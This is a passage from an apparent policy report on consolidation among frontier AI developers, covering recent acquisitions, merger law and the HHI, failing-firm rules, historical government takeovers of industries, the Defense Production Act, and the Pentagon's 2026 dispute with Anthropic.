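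| Combination with a funder, supplier or distributor | SpaceX and xAI | February 2026 | About $250 billion | None |
| The same | SpaceX and Cursor | August 2026 | $60 billion | None |
| The same | Nvidia and Hugging Face | Agreed September 2026, not yet complete | $12.93 billion | None |
| Hiring staff and licensing technology | Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | One contender fewer |
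| The same | Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | None, but one independent chip designer lost its leaders |
| Minority stake with a cloud contract | Microsoft and OpenAI | From 2019 | About $13 billion | Helped OpenAI reach the frontier |
| The same | Amazon and Anthropic | 2023–24 | $8 billion | Helped Anthropic reach the frontier |

### What the deals did

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. For nine years it ran DeepMind separately from Google Brain, the group behind the transformer. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet combined the two to pool their staff and compute. The new group released its first Gemini model that December, but Google did not top the Epoch Capabilities Index until March 2025, almost two years after the merger. The delay suggests that the benefits of combining two laboratories take time to appear, even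 when the laboratories already have the same owner. It doesn't show that merging was a mistake, because the two groups might have done worse apart.

SpaceX gave xAI money rather than a second research team. SpaceX recorded a net loss of $4.94 billion for 2025 once its accounts included xAI's debt, and it doubled its capital spending to $20.7 billion, mostly on AI, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. An independent xAI might have struggled to raise that much, so the deal may have preserved a competitor. SpaceX is now negotiating a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, and could announce it as early as December, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX-Tesla mega merger could be announced in December*. That merger would give xAI a larger parent but would not reduce the number of leading AI developers.

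In April 2026 SpaceX secured the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to work together, according to the Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It chose to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about 20 times the startup's annualised revenue of $3 billion. The purchase brought xAI new engineers after it had lost dozens, and more than 3,000 customers who each paid at least $100,000 a year. Cursor got access to SpaceX's chips. The two companies released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, and the purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The purchase has not yet brought xAI close to first place.

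Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the price includes up to $1 billion to keep Hugging Face's employees, and that Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia is not a leading model developer, but owning the site could let it affect how easily other developers catch up with the leaders. If it made models that run on competitors' chips harder to find, trailing developers that depend on those chips would lose users and outside help. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with many chip, cloud and AI companies. Developers could also move to other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can upload it elsewhere if its licence allows.

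Microsoft's deal with Inflection removed a contender. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and in early March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its technology. Inflection survived but turned to selling software to businesses and stopped competing to build the most advanced models. It might have run out of money even without the deal, because its chatbot had few users compared with ChatGPT.

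### When rivals own shares in each other

Investments by cloud companies have so far created competitors more often than they have removed them. Without that money, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have been able to afford the chips they needed.

These stakes can still weaken competition. Suppose Google owned 10% of Anthropic. If a customer who brought Google $100 of profit moved to Anthropic and was just as profitable there, Google would get $10 of it back through its shares, so it would have slightly less reason to compete for that customer. An investor with shares in two rivals has more to gain if they avoid a price war, since it would lose money on both investments. Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

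An investor's influence over a developer depends on its rights. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, but OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's filing for its share sale. An investor that also supplies most of a developer's computing capacity may have more influence through the supply contract than through its shares. Both developers now buy computing capacity from several suppliers, which limits that influence.

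### Attempts to combine leading developers

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, according to press reports, it approached Anthropic about a merger and asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman. He declined both offers. Ilya Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, testified in 2025 that he had opposed a merger, that other directors were more favourable, and that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had considered in one weekend a deal that would normally take months to negotiate, though competition authorities could still have blocked it.

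In February 2025 a group led by Musk, with xAI's backing, offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The board rejected the offer. If it had accepted, Musk would have controlled two leading developers.

OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI, if that project shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

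OpenAI has not publicly invoked its charter's promise to stop competing with a qualifying rival and help it instead. The charter lets OpenAI decide whether a rival qualifies, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce the promise. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new flagship model eight days after Anthropic's record-setting Fable 5.2, so the promise appears to have little effect on how it competes. If OpenAI did honour it, the leading developer would gain a powerful helper and lose a competitor without having to acquire OpenAI.

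A hostile takeover of a leading American developer would be difficult. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and Google's founders hold about half of Alphabet's votes. Price is another obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth more than $1 trillion, and only a few companies could offer that much, even in their own shares.

Mergers are also likely to stay within one country. The American and Chinese governments would almost certainly stop a leading developer in one country from buying one in the other. Mergers alone could therefore reduce each country to a single developer, but they couldn't leave only one in the world.

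### How merger law measures concentration

American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. To judge whether a merger between competitors is likely to do so, the authorities usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which the Department of Justice defines as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000, and 100 firms with 1% each have an index of 100. Squaring the shares gives large firms much more weight than small ones. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², which is 2ab.

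The next table applies this to four imaginary developers with shares of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%.

| Merger | Shares afterwards | HHI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35, 30, 20, 15 | 2,750 | – |
| Third and fourth | 35, 35, 30 | 3,350 | 600 |
| First and fourth | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 | 1,050 |
| First and second | 65, 20, 15 | 4,850 | 2,100 |

Under their 2023 guidelines, the US agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The earlier guidelines, from 2010, set the limits at 2,500 for the index and 200 for the increase, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). All three mergers in the table exceed both the old and the new limits. The companies can try to rebut the presumption in court, for example by showing that new competitors could easily enter the market.

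The result depends heavily on which companies count as part of the market. Goldstein and Salib count only three, or perhaps three and a half, developers at the frontier. With three equal firms, a merger of two would raise the index from 3,333 to 5,556. If the market also includes close followers and has twelve equal firms, a merger of two would raise it only from 833 to 972, far below the limit. Real shares are much less equal. In Menlo Ventures' late-2025 estimates, Anthropic had 40% of American companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares give an index of at least 2,770, and a merger of OpenAI and Google would have added 1,134.

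The index works poorly for the kinds of deals AI companies have made. When a developer buys a supplier or distributor, the index need not change, because the two companies have no shares of the same market to combine. Buying a promising start-up also barely changes it. If a firm with 10% of the market takes over one with 1%, the index rises by only 20, even if the start-up would later have become a serious rival.

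### Why some deals escape review

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and wait before completing it. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that this duty applies to purchases of voting shares, assets or stakes in unincorporated businesses. A company that hires a start-up's staff and buys a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the start-up free to license its technology to others, often buys none of these. The deal can then take effect before any official reviews it.

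The agencies can still sue afterwards if they think the deal has harmed competition. But a court cannot order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory, and the start-up's models would be out of date by the time a case ended.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has started to examine staff-and-licence deals more closely. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that FTC staff were checking whether companies had structured some of these deals to avoid having to notify regulators. The next month, a group of senators asked for investigations of specific deals. In March, the FTC asked for public comments on whether companies should have to report such deals. It expects to propose new notification rules by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026), but it has not committed to covering staff-and-licence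 deals.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has more freedom here, because staff and their know-how can count as a business under British law. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. It found it had no power to review Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for over a year and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

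The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for the Commission to review the deal on its own authority. Seven EU countries asked it to act on their behalf, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that countries can't refer mergers they have no power to review themselves. The Commission has since overhauled its guidelines for assessing mergers for the first time in 20 years (Mayer Brown, *Antitrust At Scale*, 2026), but guidelines don't change which deals it can review.

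The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department has also examined Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. One question is whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought Groq processors and Nvidia's networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. The inquiry may not lead to a lawsuit.

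American agencies have been fairly lenient in practice. Mondaq's review of the first half of 2026 found that large technology deals for inputs, infrastructure or distribution had drawn few in-depth reviews and no attempts to block them. But states can still challenge a merger that federal agencies allow. After the Justice Department declined to challenge the media company Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, twelve states sued, and Paramount had to accept conditions before completing the deal, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would be much easier to challenge than any AI deal so far, because both sell the same product to the same customers, but it is less certain that the federal government would choose to do so.

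### What a downturn could do

Owners rarely sell a company to a rival while investors will still fund its growth. But in a financial crisis, a developer that can't pay its bills may accept an offer it would once have refused, and regulators may allow the merger because the weaker company would go out of business anyway.

AI investors were nervous in November, when the Nasdaq had its worst week since 2020, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic each reported holding more than $130 billion during 2026, so neither is close to failure. A short slump would be more dangerous to smaller developers, though a long one could also threaten OpenAI and Anthropic, because both have promised to pay for far more compute than their current revenue can cover.

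The rule that allows mergers with failing companies is narrow, and losses alone do not satisfy it. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) explains that the company must face a grave probability of failure, have little or no hope of recovering through bankruptcy, and have found no other suitable buyer.

A large AI developer might fail the bankruptcy test because it could recover through bankruptcy. American law lets a bankrupt company abandon long-term contracts it can't afford, leaving its suppliers to claim part of their losses. This process can save a developer with popular models and too many data-centre contracts. Such a developer would probably also have other possible buyers. Amazon, Apple or Nvidia could take over a failing Anthropic without combining two of today's leaders.

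The FTC applied the rule to a struggling hospital in Ohio this year. Fairfield Medical Center agreed in November 2025 to join OhioHealth, a local competitor, but the FTC pressed it to look for other buyers. It dropped the deal and joined Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) lists what the FTC's leaders expect of such a search, including giving buyers enough time to study the company and seriously considering offers that don't threaten competition. The hospital's second deal came about ten months after the first. An AI developer that spent ten months looking for a buyer could lose many of its best staff, and its models would be nearly obsolete. In a crisis, its owners would press regulators to approve the first buyer with enough money.

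A failed AI developer's creditors would often prefer to sell to a rival, because it could pay more than a newcomer. Suppose the developer's models and staff could earn a newcomer $50 billion. A rival could earn the same $50 billion, plus perhaps $20 billion from the higher prices it could charge with one less competitor, so it could afford to bid up to $70 billion. The FTC's leaders say a company must consider any reasonable offer above what its assets would fetch in liquidation, even if a competitor offers more. In this example, the creditors would have to give up as much as $20 billion to preserve competition.

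Some of those creditors would also be the developer's suppliers. In an American bankruptcy, creditors often accept shares in the reorganised company instead of the money they are owed. Google has sold Anthropic many years of computing capacity, so if Anthropic failed, Google could end up with a much larger stake in a direct competitor without having planned to acquire one. Regulators could still object if the stake gave Google control.

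On 29 October, the Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and eleven colleagues introduced a House resolution opposing any government bailout of AI companies, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). They want failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, without emergency loans or new capital from the government. The resolution would not have the force of law. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress. His party won control of Congress in November. Senator Adam Schiff plans a similar resolution in the Senate.

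Some conservatives agree with them. The Townhall opinion article *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argues that companies and investors take more care when they don't expect a rescue, and urges Republicans to support the same rule.

Refusing to bail out failing AI developers could leave fewer of them. Google and Meta could use their advertising revenue to survive a slump that ruined an independent competitor, then hire its staff and rent its data centres. A bailout might help that competitor stay in business, but it could also fund a merger. In March 2008, for example, the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help the bank JPMorgan Chase take over its failing rival Bear Stearns.

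The resolution put before the House of Representatives (2026) seems meant to address this risk, since it calls for bankruptcies that promote competition and do not further concentrate the technology industry. It also calls for giving priority to pension and retirement funds. If those funds had lent money to a failed developer, they would recover the most by selling it to the highest bidder, which might well be one of the remaining leaders.

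## How governments have merged or taken over companies

The Federal Reserve helped decide who would own Bear Stearns by lending money to JPMorgan Chase, although the government didn't take over Bear Stearns itself. Governments have often gone further, and in several cases have left an industry with fewer companies. But the amount of control a government takes doesn't reliably predict how many competitors remain.

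### From customer to owner

The table lists the main instruments in order of increasing control.

| Instrument | What the state gains | Example | Does the number of competitors fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Products that meet its needs | The US Navy's purchases of early radios | Only if it buys from too few firms |
| Conditions on subsidies | Promises in return for money | US chip subsidies, whose recipients must limit expansion in China | Usually not, and subsidies may add competitors |
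| Compulsory orders | First place in the queue | Medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic | No, but other customers wait |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits and sometimes votes | The Pentagon's 2025 stake in the mining company MP Materials | No |
| Sponsored merger | One larger company, often at little public cost | China's train makers in 2015 | Yes |
| Operating control | Command of daily business while the owners keep their property | US railways, 1917–20 | No, but the firms stop competing |
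| Full ownership | Permanent control and all the profits | British railways in 1948 | Only if the state combines what it buys, as Britain did with its four main railways |

A government can use its purchases to encourage competition. Early in the twentieth century, the US Navy bought radios from several companies and asked for better equipment than the industry could yet make, according to FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I*.

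Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization begins with equity stakes, subsidies and companies' dependence on government contracts, and rarely with a seizure. Those steps can give a state a lot of influence without reducing the number of companies. But a state that owns shares in several rivals, like a private investor who does, has less reason to want them to compete.

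The number of companies can also overstate the number of independent developers. If one official can tell three AI developers what to build and make them share their results, the three act as one developer, even if each still has its own shareholders.

### The Navy and RCA, 1919

At the end of the First World War, only the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America could run a commercial radio service across the Atlantic, according to Warner's history of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). British investors owned much of the company, though the US government had taken over its stations for the war. General Electric (GE) made the best long-distance transmitter, the Alexanderson alternator. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that British Marconi wanted exclusive use of the alternator and offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters,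 then another $1 million towards development costs.

Britain already dominated undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers did not want it to dominate radio too. The Navy had hoped to run American radio itself, but Congress shelved a bill to allow it. In April 1919, naval officers urged GE to turn down the sale. They suggested that GE start its own radio service or make a deal with existing American companies, according to an early account in the magazine Radio Broadcast. That October, GE created RCA to buy out American Marconi's British shareholders and absorb the company.

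No law forced anyone to sell. The Navy relied on persuasion, its importance as a customer and the government's control of the stations. One American-controlled company replaced one British-controlled company in transatlantic radio, so the number of operators there did not fall. The larger change was that by 1921 AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company had joined GE as shareholders, and the group had pooled about 2,000 patents. Until then, no company could legally make a good radio with vacuum tubes, because each owned patents the others needed.

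RCA did what the Navy wanted. By 1944 it had more than 50 direct radio circuits to foreign countries, according to RCA's *A Quarter-Century of Radio Progress* (1944). But other radio makers had to pay RCA for licences, and in 1930 the government brought an antitrust case against the company it had helped to create. In 1932 GE and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA.

### Federal control of the railways, 1917–1920

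In late 1917 freight for the war in Europe clogged the railways leading to America's Atlantic ports. The railway companies could not easily clear the backlog together, because federal law forbade them to pool freight or revenue. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December under a 1916 army funding law that let him take over transport systems in wartime. Congress later promised each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917.

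The new US Railroad Administration ran hundreds of companies as one system. It sent freight by the most convenient route regardless of who owned the track, had railways share terminals, and cut duplicate passenger trains. It also ordered about 1,900 locomotives and 100,000 freight cars to standard designs. The congestion eased during 1918, but wages and other costs rose faster than the railways' income, and federal control cost taxpayers just over $1.1 billion. Wartime inflation makes it hard to tell how much of that loss public management caused.

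Railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused and returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, with about as many companies as before. It also told regulators to draw up a plan for merging the railways into a limited number of systems. The law didn't let regulators force owners to merge, and the plan was never carried out.

### The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Companies and a university did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the Army with building the secret towns, guarding the sites and organising the supplies that made the scientific work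 possible.

The legal basis was mostly ordinary contracts, backed by wartime powers. The First War Powers Act of 1941 gave the president more freedom in making contracts, and a second act in 1942 let him put military orders ahead of private ones, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023). The government usually paid a contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, which for DuPont was $1.

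One authority decided what each Manhattan Project contractor would build, without requiring any of them to merge. It paid for three ways of enriching uranium and for plutonium production at the same time, instead of having to choose one method. This made the project fast but very expensive, at about $2 billion. Peak yearly spending was about 0.4% of American economic output, or roughly $125 billion today. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend nearly six times that on capital projects in 2026, though not all of it on AI.

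The lasting reduction in competition came after the war. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of the plants and a monopoly on the material they produced. Private companies could not own nuclear power stations until Congress changed the law in 1954.

### The Pentagon's "Last Supper", 1993

In 1993, after the Cold War had ended, the Pentagon expected to buy far fewer weapons. At a dinner that year, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of leading defence companies that there would not be enough work for all of them. Norman Augustine, who ran the contractor Martin Marietta, named the dinner the "Last Supper".

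The Pentagon let merged contractors charge some of their reorganisation costs to defence contracts if the expected savings exceeded those costs, but it did not order any company to merge. The antitrust authorities approved most of the deals. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, but in 1998 the government sued to stop the combined company, Lockheed Martin, from buying Northrop Grumman.

The number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015, according to Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022). Acquisition Talk's *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022) quotes the Pentagon's figures for particular weapons over about three decades:

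| Product | Suppliers before | Suppliers after |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |

By 2022 the government regretted the result. The White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022) said "extreme consolidation" had reduced competition and increased risks to national security. One such risk is that only a weapon's original maker may be able to upgrade it, so the Pentagon can't switch to another company if the price is too high or the work is late.

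The harm from consolidation is harder to measure than the number of firms. The Pentagon found no significant correlation between consolidation and higher prices, according to JD Supra's *Report on the State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, possibly because it often audits contractors' costs and negotiates prices, and so depends less on rival bids than most customers do. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon's competition rate fell from 58.3% in 2014 to 50.1% in 2020, then rose to 52% in 2021. The rate was above 90% when counted by number of contract actions, so competition was apparently much less common for large contracts than for small ones.

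No one knows how many of the 51 companies would have survived the budget cuts without encouragement to merge. The Heritage Foundation's *The State of Competition in the Defense Industry* (2022) argues that competition is only a means of getting good weapons at a reasonable price, and warns against creating it where it doesn't arise by itself.

Rocket launches are better evidence that a government-sponsored merger can hold back innovation. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their government launch businesses with the Pentagon's support, which left the joint company with almost no competition to launch large military satellites. SpaceX sued in 2014 for the right to compete, won approval the following year and offered much lower prices. It could develop its rockets without the Pentagon's large launch contracts because NASA and commercial satellite companies were already paying it.

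### China's train makers, 2015

In 2000 China divided its state-owned train maker into two companies, CNR and CSR, so that they would compete. By the early 2010s they were undercutting each other for foreign orders, so the government decided to reunite them. In June 2015 CSR absorbed CNR through a share exchange and became CRRC. The state already controlled both companies, so it needed no special powers to merge them.

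China merged its two large train makers, CNR and CSR, into CRRC, which became the largest train maker in the world. CRRC no longer had to bid against another Chinese company abroad. The merger's effect on innovation is less clear. The Fuxing high-speed train entered service in 2017, but CNR and CSR had both been developing it before they merged.

Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France cited competition from the Chinese train maker CRRC when they tried to merge their train businesses. The European Commission blocked the deal in 2019 because it doubted that CRRC would soon compete for high-speed trains in Europe. The same year, the US Congress restricted the use of federal transit money to buy trains from Chinese state-owned companies. Creating a national champion therefore reduced China's access to foreign markets and gave CRRC's rivals an argument for merging too.

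### How the Defense Production Act works

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War. According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, it originally let the president requisition equipment and supplies and control wages and prices. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953, but three parts of the act, called titles, remain.

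Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. A company must generally accept such an order if it can carry it out, and the law protects it from liability if this delays other customers' orders. The two priority levels are "DO", which comes before ordinary orders, and "DX", which comes before both. Suppose a factory can make 100 parts this month and has a DX order for 50, a DO order for 60 and ordinary orders for 80. It makes 50 parts for the DX order and 50 for the DO order, and the ordinary customers get nothing until next month.

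The Pentagon puts a priority rating on almost every contract that qualifies, according to Neenan and Nicastro. Other agencies have used Title I for natural gas in 2001, for disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017, and at least 73 times for the Covid-19 response between March 2020 and September 2021. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. That power had not been used since the Cold War until the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to allocate scarce medical supplies during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

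Title III provides money to expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies. In October the administration offered oil refineries up to $150 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon has also used Title III to buy shares. In 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, which would make it the company's largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not explicitly authorise such investments. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would keep the government's stake in any company below 15% and require it to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

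Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies, block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, and sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors with some protection from antitrust law. In June Trump authorised such agreements so that munitions makers could work together on shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could use a similar agreement to share security methods or even research, which would reduce competition between them without a merger.

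Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, though its rules for voluntary agreements and foreign takeovers are permanent. The temporary parts lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) sets their current expiry date at 11 December 2026. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would renew them until 2031. The Senate had not brought its own version to the floor by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

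### What the act probably cannot do

Nothing in the remaining titles clearly lets the president take ownership of a company or make two companies merge. The government can use the priority power to order a developer to supply a service, but not to order a researcher to work there, because the power excludes employment contracts.

The president could have more influence over a developer's suppliers than over the developer itself. A priority order could require a cloud company to serve a government project before its other customers, and an allocation order might divide scarce chips between developers. A developer that lost access to chips for a year could fall too far behind to compete, even if no one took it over. It is less clear whether an order could make a developer hand over its model's weights or train a model it doesn't already offer.

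US presidents can't simply seize companies when no law authorizes it. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so without Congress, and he returned the mills.

Congress could pass a law allowing a takeover, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, probably more than $1 trillion for either OpenAI or Anthropic. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for all its DPA work in 2027, which would buy about 2% of Anthropic at the price of its November share sale. Temporary control might also be expensive. Under the railway formula, Anthropic's owners would probably receive nothing, because its average operating income over the past three years is likely to be negative. A court would be unlikely to consider that fair compensation for such a valuable company.

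### Which conditions hold for AI

War or rivalry, a dominant buyer and assets within the state's reach recur in these cases, though not in all of them.

| Case | Pressure on the government | Main buyer | What the state could seize or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | Fear of British control of radio | The Navy, for equipment | Radio stations it already held |
| Railways | War | Thousands of shippers | Track and trains |
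| Manhattan Project | War | The Army | Plants it had paid for |
| Defence mergers | Shrinking budgets | The Pentagon | Future contracts |
| CRRC | Competition for exports | China's state railway | Companies it already controlled |
| American frontier AI | Rivalry with China | Businesses and consumers | Data centres and weights, but not staff |

Rivalry between countries is clearly present in AI, but the defence mergers show that governments may also encourage mergers when demand falls. An AI slump could therefore lead to government-sponsored mergers even if relations with China improved.

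The US government is not the dominant buyer of AI. In all three cases that ended in lasting mergers, the government was the dominant buyer, and a company that can sell to millions of other customers is freer to refuse a merger. In the early 1960s, Japan's industry ministry wanted to limit the car industry to a few large groups, but its bill failed, and the motorcycle maker Honda, which did not need the ministry as a customer, began selling cars in 1963. Poneman (2024) notes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in a similar way, because private companies hold most of AI's intellectual property and pay for most of its development. China's government has more influence over its country's AI developers, but they too have many private customers.

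A government could seize data centres, but it might not gain many by taking over a developer. Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, so a new owner would mainly take on the rental payments. The model weights would be easier to take, but they would soon be out of date, and the government would need people who could build the next model.

A government that took over one AI developer could lose staff to the others. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. If the government started its own project instead, it would have to bid for the same engineers against some of the richest companies in the world, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *The government has no business in AI* points out. Taking over every leading developer at once would leave staff with fewer places to go, but some could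 move abroad or change fields. In a war, many might choose to stay, as the scientists of the Manhattan Project did.

Staff will matter less if AI takes over more of the research. If a government had seized a developer in 2023 without its researchers, it would have had a chatbot that soon became outdated. If a future model could do nearly all the work of building its successor, a government with the weights and enough chips could continue the research without most of the staff. The automation that might help one company pull ahead of its rivals would also make that company easier for a government to take over.

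## What governments have done with AI developers

As of early December 2026, no government has taken over a frontier developer or forced two of them to merge. The American government has punished one developer, influenced when others release their models, and discussed taking shares in all of them. China's government invests in several developers, influences which chips they buy, and restricts where some of their staff can travel.

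### The American steps

| Date | Step | Effect on the number of developers | Effect on state influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission, a shared research platform | None | Slightly more |
| February–March 2026 | Pentagon threatens Anthropic, then bars it from defence work | None so far | More, over any company that wants defence contracts |
| June | Federal testing before release, and limits on some models | None | More, over release dates |
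| June–July | Talks on a 5% public stake in each developer | None | Little if the shares carry no votes |
| June | Senator Sanders's plan for 50% public ownership | None directly | Possibly control of every large developer |
| September | White House accord | None | Little, because it is voluntary |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | None | Depends on its recommendations |
| November | Democrats win Congress | None yet | Probably more from 2027 |

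In his order creating the Genesis Mission, Trump calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project, according to *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill. He asks the Department of Energy, national laboratories, universities and AI companies to work together on science. The companies remain separate and keep competing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

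According to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use, but Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make its software available to the military anyway. Amodei refused and called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

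The government had used the act on AI developers before, but only to obtain information. A 2023 order by President Joe Biden, which Trump later repealed, required them to share safety test results. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips) quotes Joel Dodge, a lawyer, who said no president had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. He expected the government to lose if it tried.

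The Pentagon chose the supply chain label instead. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). xAI had also agreed to a contract, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), so the Pentagon still had at least two suppliers after giving up one.

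In March the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. A California judge struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. That ruling lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in defence work but doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

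Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

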